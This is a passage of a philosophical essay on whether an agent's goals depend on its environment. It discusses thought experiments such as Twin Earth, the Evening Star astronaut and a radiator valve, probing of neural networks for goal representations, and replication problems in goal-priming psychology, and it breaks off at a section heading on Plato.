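# Externalism about goals: whether what an agent is after depends partly on its environment

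## What it means for a goal to depend on the environment

Externalism about goals is the view that two agents with the same internal states could have different goals because their surroundings or histories differ. Internalism holds that agents with the same internal states must have the same goals. A goal here is an outcome or object that an agent's behaviour aims at. Part of the dispute is whether the agent must also represent that goal, meaning that it has some state that stands for it.

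The debate grew out of an older one about the mind in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* defines externalism as the view that what happens inside a person's body, including her brain, does not entirely determine what happens in her mind. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1970s, mostly using beliefs and the meanings of words as examples. The same question arises for goals, where internalism is close to the default view. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes the usual conception in cognitive science and computer science, in which a goal is a cognitive state that combines with what the agent knows about the world to organise its behaviour. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury, and who learns that regular stretching helps, starts to stretch. On this view, the way to find out an agent's goal is to look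 inside the agent, and some researchers now try to do this with AI systems. If externalism is true, even a complete description of the agent's inside might not be enough to determine its goal.

### Three cases

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise this difficulty with three examples. A mouse in a grid learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. A therapist explains to a client that the client is really searching for recognition. An astronaut thinks she is bound for the Evening Star, and an astronomer explains that she is on her way to Venus, which is called the Evening Star when it appears after sunset. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that an agent's goal "need not always be completely encoded in its internals", and that the external environment partly defines it.

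They spend a single paragraph on this, and the argument is compressed. Spelled out, it runs:

1. The agent is after X (cheese, recognition, Venus).
2. The agent is not aware of being after X.
3. So the agent's internal states do not completely encode X.
4. So the environment partly defines the agent's goal.

Step 3 does not follow from step 2, because an agent can encode things it is not aware of. The therapist may have noticed a wish for recognition that was already in her client, shaping whom the client phoned and what the client resented. If so, the therapist learned about the client's internal state, and the example does not support externalism. Likewise, the mouse's brain may respond to the smell or fat content of cheese through circuits that contribute nothing to awareness.

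Step 4 also has a gap. If nothing in the mouse distinguishes cheese from other yellow things, perhaps the environment supplies what the mouse lacks. But step 1 may instead have described the goal wrongly, and the mouse was only ever after yellow things, which happen to be cheese in its grid. Yellowness would then still be a proxy for an observer, because the mouse responds to it and it usually goes together with something else, but the mouse's goal would be only yellow things. Rajcic and Søgaard assume that the goal is cheese when they set up the example with a mouse that "learns to search for cheese". There may also be no fact about which of the two goals the mouse has. Rajcic and Søgaard come close to this idea elsewhere in the paper, when they ask whether a mouse wants one particular piece of cheese, any cheese at all, or an end to its hunger.

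The astronaut's case is different again because she has her destination in mind and lacks only the information that it is Venus. An internalist can say that she has one goal, that her description of it is in her head, and that the astronomer has only given another description of it.

So the cases do not establish the conclusion as they stand. They also depend on different things: the astronaut case on how a thought refers to an object, the client case on partial understanding, and the mouse case on what the mouse was rewarded for in the past. Showing that the environment defines a goal requires a comparison in which the environment changes and the agent stays the same.

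### The duplicate test

Write an agent's goal as G(s, E), where s is its internal state and E is everything else that might matter, its surroundings and its history. Internalism says that G depends on s alone:

for every s, and for any E₁ and E₂, G(s, E₁) = G(s, E₂).

Externalism denies this:

for at least one s, there are E₁ and E₂ such that G(s, E₁) ≠ G(s, E₂).

This gives us the duplicate test, in which we hold s fixed, change E, and ask whether the goal has changed. Hilary Putnam's 1975 Twin Earth story has this form. In it, a person and her molecule-for-molecule duplicate live among chemically different liquids that they both call "water".

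One genuine pair of duplicates with different goals is enough to refute internalism, so externalists need not claim that every goal varies with the environment or that internal states count for little. We can also ask whether internalism is true of a particular mental state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* says it is if having that state, with its content, supervenes purely on the subject's intrinsic properties, meaning that two subjects could not differ in whether they have the state unless they also differed intrinsically. Internalism might therefore be right about the therapist's client and wrong about the astronaut. The same entry calls content that duplicates must share "narrow" and content that can differ between them "wide".

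The test counts only differences that E makes to a goal other than through s. This excludes two ways in which agents depend on their environment. First, success depends on the world. The astronaut will not reach Venus without fuel, and the mouse will not find cheese in an empty grid. Internalists accept this, since their claim is about what an agent is after, not whether it gets it. Second, the environment gives agents many of their goals by teaching them things. Internalists accept this too, because a mouse that learns about cheese comes away with a changed brain, so E affects its goal through s.

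The result depends on where we draw the boundary around s. For people, philosophers have mostly drawn it at the skin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brie Gertler argued in 2012 that no way of separating internal from external properties sorts the recognised positions correctly, and she recommended dropping the dispute for better-defined questions. That seems too drastic for goals, since we can stipulate a boundary and then say what follows. The choice of boundary still affects the answer, as the example of an agent that keeps notes to itself will show.

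### A radiator valve

A thermostatic radiator valve is simple enough to apply the whole test to. It contains a capsule that expands as the air around it warms, restricting the flow of hot water. When set to 20 °C, the valve keeps the air at its sensor at 20 °C. In an ordinary room, the air is as warm at the sensor as elsewhere, so the room also stays at 20 °C.

An identical valve at the same setting might sit beside a hot pipe that keeps its sensor 3 °C warmer than the room. The valve still holds its sensor at 20 °C, so the room settles at 17 °C. The valve's goal could be at least three things: to keep the sensor at 20 °C, to keep the room at the 20 °C its maker intended, or to keep the room at the 17 °C the valve actually maintains.

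| What the valve is after | Ordinary room | Beside the pipe | What the goal depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The temperature at its sensor | 20 °C at the sensor, achieved | 20 °C at the sensor, achieved | s alone |
| The room temperature it was made to keep | 20 °C in the room, achieved | 20 °C in the room, missed by 3 °C | s and history |
| The room temperature it in fact keeps | 20 °C in the room, achieved | 17 °C in the room, achieved | s and present surroundings |

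An internalist would say that the valve's goal is to keep the air at its sensor at 20 °C. This one rule covers both rooms and predicts what the valve will do in any other, so it is clearly the better answer if the purpose of naming a goal is prediction. But it implies that the valve beside the pipe is working perfectly, and the person shivering in that room would disagree. This goal is also not entirely internal, because the air at the sensor is outside the valve, and a valve standing in water would hold the water at 20 °C instead. A strict internalist has to say that the goal concerns the temperature of the capsule itself.

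If the valve's goal is the purpose its maker gave it, the shivering householder is right and the valve has failed. Moving the valve from one room to the other does not change that goal. A physically identical valve would have a different goal only if it had a different history, for example if someone had designed it to keep a tray of seedlings, pressed up against the sensor, at 20 °C. That valve would be doing its job beside the pipe. The internalist will reply that the purpose belongs to the manufacturer and that the valve merely serves it. This reply is hard to resist for a valve, but it is harder to make about a mouse, which has no manufacturer.

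If the goal is whatever room temperature the valve actually maintains, it changes as soon as the valve moves, so externalism straightforwardly passes the duplicate test. The serious drawback is that a steady error could never count as an error, because whatever temperature the room settled at would become the goal. An agent should be able to miss its goal consistently.

One might object that a valve has no goal at all. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, says that a thermostat may lack desires in the ordinary sense but plausibly has goals, such as aiming at the temperature being 70 degrees. He does not say what this is the temperature of, which is the question at issue in the pipe example. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, a response to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's readiness to ascribe wants to thermostats, offers a stricter standard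 called the unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those episodes. Saying that the animal wants food groups them together, and so gives information that the chemical explanations do not. A radiator valve does one thing by one mechanism, so by this standard, talk of its goal seems to add nothing. But the ambiguity remains even if valves have no goals, because a mouse plainly meets the unity condition, and one can still ask whether it is after the thing it detects or the thing that usually comes with it.

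### Four claims about dependence

The sentence "a goal depends on the environment" can express four separate claims. Telling them apart requires distinguishing content from carrier. A state's content is what the state is about. Its carrier, which philosophers often call the vehicle, is the physical thing that has the content, such as a brain state or a sentence on paper. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, externalism about content and externalism about carriers are logically independent, and people who hold one often reject the other.

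The claim that the environment fixes a goal's content fits the astronaut best. If her duplicate lived under a sky where a different planet shone in the evening, the duplicate would be bound for that planet. Her goal can still be inside her, as Donald Davidson's comparison with sunburn shows. Sunburn is a condition of the skin, but a burn is sunburn only if the sun caused it. Two patches of skin could match in every detail while only one was sunburnt, because something else had burned the other. A doctor who could examine only the skin could therefore describe the damage completely and not know whether it was sunburn. Similarly, a state can be wholly inside an agent even though its classification depends on something outside.

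A more specific claim is that an agent's past, in evolution or in learning, settles what its present state is about. Chalmers describes teleological theories of content as relying on what a state correlated with in the environment where the creature evolved, or perhaps where it learned. An agent's past and present surroundings can support conflicting answers about what it is after. If a mouse learned its habits among cheese and is then put in a grid of yellow plastic blocks, it is still after cheese judged by its history, but its present surroundings contain only plastic.

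Dependence on the environment could instead mean that an agent's surroundings guide it and keep it on course. Rajcic and Søgaard finish with a proposal of this kind, calling for methods that treat goal-directed behaviour as emerging through interaction with the environment, without an explicit internal representation of the goal. Their three cases do not support this proposal. A walker may follow signs to a destination she already had in mind, and an internalist about goals can accept that the signs guide her. Conversely, a spacecraft could steer entirely by an internal map towards a destination that counts as Venus only because of the spacecraft's surroundings.

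Finally, the carrier may lie outside the agent. In the standard example, published by Andy Clark and David Chalmers in 1998, Otto has early Alzheimer's disease and writes useful facts in a notebook. When he wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and sets off for 53rd Street. On the usual interpretation, Clark and Chalmers argued that the sentence in the notebook plays the role of a belief and should count as one of Otto's beliefs. If that is right, a note of what he means to do that afternoon might count as one of his goals. This would change the duplicate test, because once the notebook is part of Otto, its text belongs to s, and a man with a different note is no longer his duplicate. Someone can therefore hold that some goals are located outside the skull and still be an internalist about what they are goals for, provided they draw the boundary of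 the agent widely enough.

### Looking inside an artificial agent

An artificial neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple connected units. Its weights set the strength of the connections; training adjusts them, and they then stay fixed in ordinary use. Its activations are the values the units take while the network processes a particular input. Chalmers pairs weights with standing attitudes, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, and activations with attitudes that are active at the moment. In a duplicate test on a network, it is natural to let s include both the weights and the activations.

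A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, often written π(a | x) for action a in situation x. The network's weights determine its policy. A reward function assigns a number to each experience, and reinforcement learning adjusts the network to accumulate more reward. The reward function is part of the training set-up, and the trained network need not contain a copy of it. A utility function similarly assigns a number to each outcome, and an observer may use one to describe what an agent seems to be after.

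Abel and Ho point out that such numbers, like a reward of "7", mean nothing by themselves. They say reward is a notation for preferences between ways of behaving. Doubling every utility and adding five leaves those preferences unchanged. So a researcher who found a table of values inside a network would have found a carrier, but would still have to work out its content.

The usual tool for that job is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a specified piece of information from a network's weights or activations. To look for a representation of cats, they record the network's activations for pictures of cats and of other things, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, move step by step through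 a grid towards a goal square. Their probes recovered a coarse map of the grid from the model's activations, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal.

This is good evidence that something inside the model varies with where the goal square is. But the description "goal square" came from the experimenters, who could see the grid. Chalmers allows for this in the larger project of working out a system's beliefs and goals, where the interpreter uses the facts about the computation "plus relevant environmental facts". Without those environmental facts, an interpreter can make mistakes, as the radiator valve shows. A probe that learned in ordinary rooms to read the room's temperature from the state of the valve's capsule would always be right in those rooms, but its reading would be three degrees too high beside the pipe.

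## Wanting a thing one has not fully identified

The astronaut in Rajcic and Søgaard's example is flying to Venus without knowing it. She describes her destination as "the Evening Star", which is incomplete because it does not identify the planet, and mistaken because a planet is not a star. Yet if she arrives at Venus, it will not be by accident. To decide what her goal is, we need an account of how someone can want a particular thing under a poor description of it.

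### Two names for one planet

Gottlob Frege, a German logician, made the Evening Star a standard example in 1892. Venus appears after sunset for some months and before sunrise for others, and people once called it the Evening Star and the Morning Star accordingly. Anyone can know without astronomy that the Evening Star is the Evening Star, but somebody had to discover that the Evening Star is the Morning Star. If a name contributed only the thing it names to a sentence, these two statements would convey the same information. Frege therefore distinguished a name's reference, the thing it names, from its sense, the way it presents that thing, so that the two names for Venus share a reference but differ in sense.

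Rajcic and Søgaard's astronomer explains that the astronaut is "not really on her way to the Evening Star, but to Venus". This is literally false, since nobody can reach Venus without reaching the Evening Star. The astronaut learns another sense with the same reference.

The sense still affects what she does. If mission control orders all ships bound for Venus to turn back, she will fly on, not realizing that the order applies to her. A full account of her goal has to mention both the planet, which determines whether she has arrived, and her way of thinking about it, which determines how she responds to news and orders along the way.

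### A particular sloop, or any sloop

The American philosopher W. V. Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, pointed out that "I want a sloop" has two readings. On the relational reading, there is a certain boat that the speaker wants. On the notional reading, the speaker wants "mere relief from slooplessness", and any sloop would do. If ∃x means "there is some x such that" and ∧ means "and", the readings are:

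relational: ∃x (x is a sloop ∧ I wish that I have x)

notional: I wish that ∃x (x is a sloop ∧ I have x)

Quine attributed the ambiguity to two senses of the verb. S. Marc Cohen (2008) observes in lecture notes that, when the two readings are written out this way, they seem to differ only in whether "there is some x" stands outside the wish or inside it. On either account, we would expect the two readings to go with different behaviour. If somebody else buys the boat, a notional buyer looks for another sloop, while a relational buyer makes the new owner an offer.

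The astronaut's wish is ambiguous in the same way. Venus eventually moves into the morning sky, and Jupiter is then often the brightest planet in the evening. If she wanted to reach whatever shines brightest after sunset, she should now change course for Jupiter, but if she wanted to reach the thing she had been looking at, she should continue to Venus. Rajcic and Søgaard's example works best on the second, relational reading, on which there is a definite planet for the astronomer to identify.

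Quine used a story about belief to explain a difficulty in the relational reading. Ralph has glimpsed a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously and believes that he is a spy. Ralph has also once seen a grey-haired man at the beach, a pillar of the community, and believes that he is not a spy. Unknown to Ralph, they are the same man, Bernard J. Ortcutt. Does Ralph believe that Ortcutt is a spy? Quine's solution was to recognise a relation between a believer, an attribute and an object. Ralph believes two attributes *of* Ortcutt, being a spy and not being a spy, whatever name we use for Ortcutt. Quine adds that Ralph does not thereby contradict himself, because he never combines the two attributes in one belief.

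Quine extended the treatment to striving and wishing, so we can say that the astronaut strives, of Venus, to reach it, even if she has never heard the name "Venus". Suppose she has also resolved to stay away from the Morning Star because she read that its surface is hot enough to melt lead. She then strives to reach Venus and strives to avoid it, without making any error in reasoning. A list of the objects she seeks and avoids would make her look incoherent, so to make sense of her course we need to know how she thinks of those objects.

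A fitting description is not enough to make a desire relational. Someone may want to shake hands with the tallest person in Norway, whoever that is, without wanting to shake hands with Kari in particular, even if Kari is the tallest. The astronaut, by contrast, has seen Venus on many evenings, and her idea of the Evening Star came from those sightings. This causal history also explains why her thought is still about the planet she saw, even though she took it for a star and no star fits her description.

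### Water, gold and arthritis

If a causal link with an object helps determine what someone wants, replacing the object should change the want. Putnam's Twin Earth story replaces water with "twater", a liquid that looks and tastes the same but contains no hydrogen or oxygen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version is set in 1750, before anyone knew the composition of water. When someone on Earth says that water is wet, a fact about water makes her remark true, but when her duplicate on Twin Earth utters the same sounds, a fact about twater makes them true. Putnam concluded that their words differ in meaning.

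Colin McGinn in 1977 and Tyler Burge in 1979 extended this conclusion from words to attitudes. When we report that someone believes or desires that something is the case, the words after "that" give the content of the attitude. If those words mean different things for the two speakers, their beliefs and desires differ too. A thirsty woman on Earth therefore wants a glass of water, while her duplicate wants a glass of twater.

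The argument is less secure for this desire than for the corresponding belief. Suppose someone hands the woman on Earth a glass of twater, and it quenches her thirst. If all she wanted was something to quench her thirst, she has got it, and she and her duplicate had the same goal all along. A desire for gold is a better example. If a jeweller sells a woman a ring made of undetectable imitation gold, she has not got what she wanted, even if she never finds out. Her duplicate, who lives where the metal called "gold" is chemically the same as the imitation, would get what she wanted from the same ring. So the argument carries over to people who want a certain kind of stuff, but not to people who want only what the stuff does for them. Using gold also avoids the problem that human bodies are mostly water, so an exact duplicate could not live on a planet without any.

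Burge's thought experiment varies the community rather than the chemistry. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, a man called Larry has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis and also believes that he has it in his thigh. He is wrong, because arthritis affects only joints, and he would accept a doctor's correction. Burge then imagines a Larry whose body and history are the same when described without mentioning anything outside him, but whose community's doctors use "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh. There Larry's belief is true, and it is about this wider condition, which the Encyclopedia calls tharthritis.

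Now suppose that Larry wants to leave his savings to research on arthritis. In the actual community, a charity that studies only joints would carry out his wish. In the imagined community, he wants to support research on tharthritis, and a charity that studied only joints would carry out just part of his wish. The words that he uses to make his bequest get their meaning from experts to whom he defers, and what he wants depends on what those experts mean. (*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) applies externalist theories of meaning of this sort to AI systems.)

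Tim Crane objected in 1991 that the patient has the same dispositions in both communities and therefore the same concept, tharthritis. On this view, Larry wants to support research on tharthritis even in the actual community, and has merely chosen the wrong word for it. But if the doctor corrected him, Larry would probably not ask for a charity that matched his earlier misunderstanding. He would say that he had always meant to help people with arthritis and had been wrong about what it was. By contrast, he would still want the pain in his thigh treated if he learned that the ailment had a different name, and he would want this in either community. Burge's argument therefore applies to Larry's bequest but gives no reason to think that his wish for relief depends on other people's words.

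### The astronaut's twin

We can now return to the astronaut's duplicate and run the test in full. The duplicate grew up in another planetary system, and we can call the planet in her evening sky Tarn. She too calls the light "the Evening Star", has trained for years to reach it, and has just taken off. If E₁ is the astronaut's surroundings and history, and E₂ the duplicate's, then:

G(s, E₁) = reaching Venus

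G(s, E₂) = reaching Tarn

An example in *Knowledge and belief* (Williamson 2015) shows why it is implausible to reply, as an internalist might, that both women want to reach Venus and the duplicate is simply in the wrong place to do it. A pilot believes that he is flying above the Atlantic, and his duplicate on a distant copy of Earth is flying above an identical ocean, also called "the Atlantic". If the duplicate believed that he was above our Atlantic, he would be wrong by billions of miles. But he knows where he is just as well as the pilot on Earth does, so his belief must be about his own ocean. By the same reasoning, if the astronaut's duplicate wanted to reach Venus, she would be far off course, but she is navigating perfectly well to Tarn, so Tarn must be the planet she wants to reach.

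This result requires the relational reading. Suppose instead that both astronauts want to reach whatever shines brightest in their evening sky, and would change course if something else became brighter. Then there is a good case that they share one goal, which Venus satisfies for one of them and Tarn for the other. So the astronaut's own dispositions, including what she would do when Venus left the evening sky, partly determine whether her goal depends on her environment in this way.

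The test shows that the astronaut's goal depends partly on her environment, as externalists claim, because nothing inside her, taken by itself, makes her destination Venus rather than Tarn. But it does not support the idea that the goal is missing from her head. She can calculate when to launch, worry about the landing, and think about the planet at noon, when she cannot see it. Throughout, an internal representation of Venus guides her planning, even though she does not know that the planet is called Venus and is also the Morning Star.

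### What the twins share

Many internalists accept these verdicts but reply that they concern only wide content. They argue that the two astronauts also share a narrow content, roughly "the bright thing I see from here in the evening". This shared content picks out Venus for one astronaut and Tarn for her duplicate because they use it in different places. The word "I" works similarly. It always stands for the speaker, so it picks out a different person depending on who says it.

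In the notation of the duplicate test, we can write the narrow content as a function, N_s, which depends only on the internal state s. Given an environment, it yields the object the agent is after:

G(s, E) = N_s(E)

The externalist takes the astronaut's goal to be the value of this function, which is Venus, while the internalist takes it to be the function itself, which both astronauts have.

A good argument for the internalist's choice comes from cases where the thing wanted does not exist. Paul Boghossian described a "Dry Earth", whose inhabitants are our duplicates but only seem to see a liquid in their rivers and taps. Imagine a third astronaut, identical to the other two, whose Evening Star has always been a hallucination. There is no planet that she wants to reach, yet she trains, takes off and steers with as much purpose as the others. It would be strange to conclude that she has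 no goal. Quine similarly observed that a person can hunt unicorns although there are none. Narrow content gives all three astronauts something in common that explains why they prepare in the same way.

It is harder to state exactly what this content is. "The bright thing I see from here in the evening" will not do, because evening is when the sun goes down, and the duplicate has a different sun. We could replace "evening" with a description of how the sky looks, and then replace "bright" and "see" in a similar way, but it is unclear where this would end. Williamson compares the search for a mind without relations to the world with peeling away layers "in search of pure onion". An internalist can avoid the problem by defining N_s as a table that lists what the agent would be after in each environment. But to fill in the table, we must already know how to work out the agent's wide goal in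 each environment, so narrow content would be derived from wide content and could not explain it.

Even if internalists can solve this problem, they concede a lot in their reply. Someone who knew everything about the astronaut's narrow content, but nothing about where she lived, could not tell whether she was after Venus or Tarn, or whether a given landing was a success. Narrow content is also a poor guide to whether goals agree or conflict. Two chess opponents may each think "I want to win", with the same narrow content, but only one of them can get what she wants. If they wanted the same outcome, one could resign and both would be satisfied. So if a goal is the outcome or object at which behaviour aims, narrow content is at most a rule for finding the goal in a given environment. If researchers could read only narrow content from an artificial network's weights and activations, they too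 would have at most a rule for finding its goal.

### Which state explains the behaviour?

Internalists can accept all this and still maintain that the narrow state is what moves the ship. Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher, gave a famous version of the argument in 1980. Magnus and Cohen (2003), in *Williamson on Knowledge and Psychological Explanation*, set out the reasoning behind it, which runs as follows:

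1. Psychology explains behaviour by causal generalisations, for example that thirsty people tend to drink.
2. These generalisations group people by their causal powers, meaning what their states can bring about.
3. Causal powers depend only on what a thing is like in itself.
4. So the states that explain behaviour must depend only on what is inside the head.

McGinn supported the third step with a comparison to billiard balls, whose effects depend on their local properties. Davidson's sunburn example also fits this step, since an identical burn from a lamp would hurt just as much.

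Fodor directed the argument against a psychology of knowledge, but wide content seems to extend it to belief and desire. Internalists respond by dividing each attitude into a narrow factor and a broad one. The astronaut stands in a certain computational relation to an inner representation, φ, which means that she reaches Venus. Her duplicate stands in the same relation to a representation of the same type, and this relation moves both women's hands on the controls. Whether φ is about Venus or Tarn makes no difference to how their hands move.

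Burge answered in 1986 that psychologists usually try to explain actions, and only rarely how hands move. We usually describe actions by their objects. One astronaut flew to Venus and the other to Tarn. These are different actions, and the obvious explanation of the difference is that one wanted to reach Venus and the other Tarn.

Fodor replied in 1987 that we should compare causal powers in the same surroundings. If we secretly swapped the astronauts while they slept, the one from Earth would wake up, see Tarn shining ahead and steer towards it, as her duplicate would have. Their psychology was therefore the same, and their destinations differed because of their locations. This seems right about what causes each movement. However, an explanation that combines the narrow state with the location uses the same information as one that cites the wide goal, since N_s and E together determine G.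 Both sides can accept the same causes and still disagree about how to group the cases.

Grouping goals by their object is useful for some predictions, and grouping them by how the agent thinks of that object is useful for others. Suppose three pilots set out for the same planet. The first knows it as the Evening Star, the second as the Morning Star, and the third only as a set of coordinates. Their narrow states have little in common, but because all three want to reach Venus, we can predict that they will end up in the same place. If an astronaut seeks the Evening Star and avoids the Morning Star, however, knowing that both are Venus isn't enough to predict her next move, and we also need to know how she thinks of her destination.

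Williamson went further and argued that a wide state can sometimes predict better than any narrow substitute. His main example is knowledge, which is wide because nobody can know something false. *A State of Mind* (2000) argues that knowing is a mental state in its own right, whereas believing truly is a mental state combined with a fact about the world. In one of Williamson's cases, a burglar ransacks a house all night, although the risk of getting caught grows the longer he stays. Williamson explains this by saying that the burglar knew there was a diamond in the house. *Does Knowing Figure Ineliminably in Causal Explanations?* (2008) quotes and criticises this case.

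Suppose we say instead that he truly believed it. He might then have got this belief from someone who told him that the diamond was under the bed, when in fact it was in a drawer in the study. His belief that there is a diamond in the house would be true, but he would probably give up after looking under the bed. Let A mean that the burglar searches all night, K that he enters knowing there is a diamond in the house, and B′ that he enters believing this truly without knowing it. Williamson's claim is that:

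Pr(A | K) > Pr(A | B′)

Williamson's later essay explains how this can happen even if only internal states cause behavior at each moment. An action takes time, and during that time the world can support or undermine the belief that began it. A reporter who knows that a politician is at home is more likely to keep knocking when nobody answers than one who merely has a true belief that the politician is there.

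The burglars in this comparison are not duplicates, however, because one has a thought about the bed that the other lacks. *reply to holmen on williamson* (2009) instead compares the burglar with a duplicate whose conviction is equally strong but whose belief has become false through a freak quantum event. The duplicate lacks knowledge but searches in the same way. This suggests that the strength of the burglar's conviction keeps him searching, whether or not he knows.

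Magnus and Cohen reply differently to a case like the reporter's, proposing to replace knowledge with true belief that will survive scrutiny. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 of every 100 burglars who know about the diamond search until dawn. Of 100 who believe truly without knowing, 50 have beliefs that would survive a night of failing to find it, and 45 of those 50 search until dawn. The 50 whose beliefs would not survive all give up. Then Pr(A | K) is 0.9, which is higher than Pr(A | B′) at 0.45, as Williamson predicts. But among the burglars whose beliefs would survive, the probability is also 0.9, so knowledge has no advantage over durable true belief.

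Williamson responds to such proposals in general by arguing that any substitute not equivalent to knowledge will differ from it causally in some possible case. The 2008 post objects that this assumes what he needs to prove. A burglar's belief might fall short of knowledge only because it could so easily have been false, for instance if the owner had nearly taken the diamond to the bank that morning. It is hard to see why this near miss would make the burglar leave early. A commenter replies that whatever makes the belief so fragile will usually affect the search. Neither side has a proof, but the burden of proof seems to fall on Williamson, since his claim covers every possible substitute.

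The burglar is also after the diamond in every version of the story, so the case concerns what he knows and does not show that his goal is wide. Williamson's point about time applies more easily to goals. The astronaut will fly for months, and her first estimate of the planet's position may be poor. If she keeps Venus in view and corrects her course by it, her early errors will matter less and less. Knowing that she wants to reach Venus may then let us predict where she will be in four months better than a complete description of her brain at take-off, which would fit a journey to Tarn equally well. An internalist can predict this equally well by adding which planet the light comes from, but that is a fact about her environment.

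## Pursuing what one only partly understands

The astronaut can point to her destination even though she misdescribes it. The therapist's client is worse placed, because she would name the wrong thing if someone asked what she was after. Rajcic and Søgaard describe her in one sentence, so we will fill in the details. Suppose she has left three jobs in five years and says she left each one for better pay. Her therapist notices that she always resigned within weeks of a manager taking credit for her work. She also turned down her best-paid offer ever because nobody at the interview had read her reports. The therapist tells her that she is really searching for recognition, and after some thought she agrees.

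### What was true before the session

Perhaps the client already wanted recognition but could not report it. On this hidden-want account, some state of her brain makes her feel relieved when she gets credit and hurt when she doesn't. That state leads her to resign, although she thinks only of pay when she asks herself why. Such a want is inside her, so it does not support externalism.

We can divide the client's internal state s into r, what she can report about herself, and u, everything else inside her. Her lack of awareness shows that r does not determine her goal, since someone with the same r and a different u might have a different goal. But to support externalism, the example would have to include two people who share both r and u and still have different goals, and it does not.

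An externalist could reply that other people decide what counts as recognition, as doctors decide what counts as arthritis. That may be true, but it would be equally true of a client who knew she wanted recognition, so a client's lack of awareness would add nothing to the argument.

A second possibility is that "seeking recognition" describes a pattern in the client's conduct rather than a particular state inside her. Rajcic and Søgaard contrast theories that treat a reason as an internal cause of action with Daniel Dennett's, which treats it as the best explanation anyone could give of the action. The therapist's explanation is better than the client's because it predicts which jobs she will leave. But her duplicate would leave the same jobs in the same circumstances, so the explanation fits them both. Even if the duplicate came into existence last week and only seems to remember resigning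 three times, we should still expect her to resign when a manager takes credit for her work.

The pattern account supports externalism only if the goal also depends on the interpreter. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts successfully in its own context. Another therapist might say the client is avoiding humiliation and predict her resignations just as well. If each interpretation gave her a goal, she could acquire a new one by changing therapists, even if she never heard what the new therapist thought. More plausibly, the two therapists have described the same dispositions in different words.

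Finally, the want may have formed only when the therapist named it. Before the session, the client had resentments and vague wishes that could have developed in several directions. After the therapist used the word "recognition", these became a single want, and the client now chooses jobs by whether she will get credit for her work. In this case the therapist did help to create the goal, but she did so by changing the client's internal state, just as experience changes the brain of a mouse that learns about cheese.

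This naming account would support externalism only if duplicates could have different goals before they see their therapists. Suppose one will hear "recognition" and the other "independence", and each will accept what she hears. After their sessions, their goals will differ, but so will their brains. An externalist would have to say that their goals already differed the week before, because of what someone was going to tell them. It seems much more likely that neither had yet settled on a goal.

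We can't tell from the client's agreement whether she had a hidden want or acquired a new one, since she might have agreed to anything her therapist said with enough confidence. It would help to know whether she would have rejected "independence" if her therapist had suggested it, and whether she had stayed happily in a badly paid job where people credited her work.

### Goals activated without awareness

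Psychologists have tried to produce something like a hidden want in the laboratory. Bargh, Lee-Chai and colleagues (2001), in *The automated will*, proposed that a goal can become active outside awareness and then guide behaviour much as a conscious goal does. They tested this with priming, in which researchers show people words or pictures and look for effects on what they do next. In the first experiment, 78 people solved a word-search puzzle. One group's puzzle contained words such as "win", "compete" and "succeed", while the other's contained neutral words such as "ranch" and "carpet". Everyone then did more word-search puzzles, and those who had seen the achievement words found more of the hidden words.

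In *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, Harris, Coburn and colleagues (2013) estimated this effect at d = 0.70, which is large for a few words in a puzzle. Here d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups.

From this result alone, the words might only have brought the idea of success to mind without activating a goal. Bargh and colleagues reasoned that a goal should grow stronger until the person attains it. When they put a five-minute task between the first puzzle and the later ones, the effect more than doubled. In two further experiments, they reported that primed participants persisted despite an obstacle and returned to a task after an interruption, as people do when they consciously pursue a goal.

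Harris and colleagues repeated the basic experiment and the version with a delay. Participants drew folded, taped puzzles from a box, so the experimenter could not know who had received which words. In the basic experiment, with 98 participants, the primed group found an average of 17.81 words and the neutral group 19.36, the opposite of the predicted difference. In the delayed version, with 66 participants, the averages were 19.28 and 19.29. If the true effect had been 0.70, the two experiments would have had chances of 93% and 80% of detecting it. They could easily have missed an effect of 0.20, but so could the original experiment.

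Other priming effects have replicated little better. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) found 70 close replications, of which 17%, or about twelve, gave a significant result in the original direction. At least one original author took part in 18 of the replications, and twelve of those succeeded, so the 52 independent replications seem to have produced no successes.

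The case for priming now rests mainly on meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, pooled 351 studies and found an average effect of 0.37, which remained stable after several adjustments for publication bias. They also found that words for behaviour had less effect when participants valued the behaviour less, as we would expect if the words activated goals. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) objects that this evidence comes mostly from old studies that were not preregistered. According to Shanks and Vadillo (2021), in *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming*, 62% of ordinary studies of priming with money had positive results, but only 11% of preregistered ones did. They also point out that one meta-analysis put the effect of primed goals in workplaces at 0.68, twice the 0.34 that another found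 for goals people set explicitly. It is hard to believe that a prime such as a photograph of a woman winning a race improves someone's work more than an explicit goal does.

These experiments are therefore poor evidence that people have goals they are unaware of, but they are also poor evidence against the hidden-want account. Even if a few words in a puzzle fail to give students a goal for ten minutes, years of experience may still make someone sensitive to slights. The students also presumably knew that they wanted to do well at the puzzles, even if they did not know that the words were meant to influence them. An internalist could have accepted every result even if Bargh and colleagues had been right, because on their account the words activated a goal inside the participant. Srinivasan (2014), in *Are there really autonomous “unconscious” goals that drive behavior?*, questions whether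 unconscious goals operate on their own, and places conscious goals at the higher levels of a nested system of control, which are also inside the agent.

### Plato on wanting what is really good

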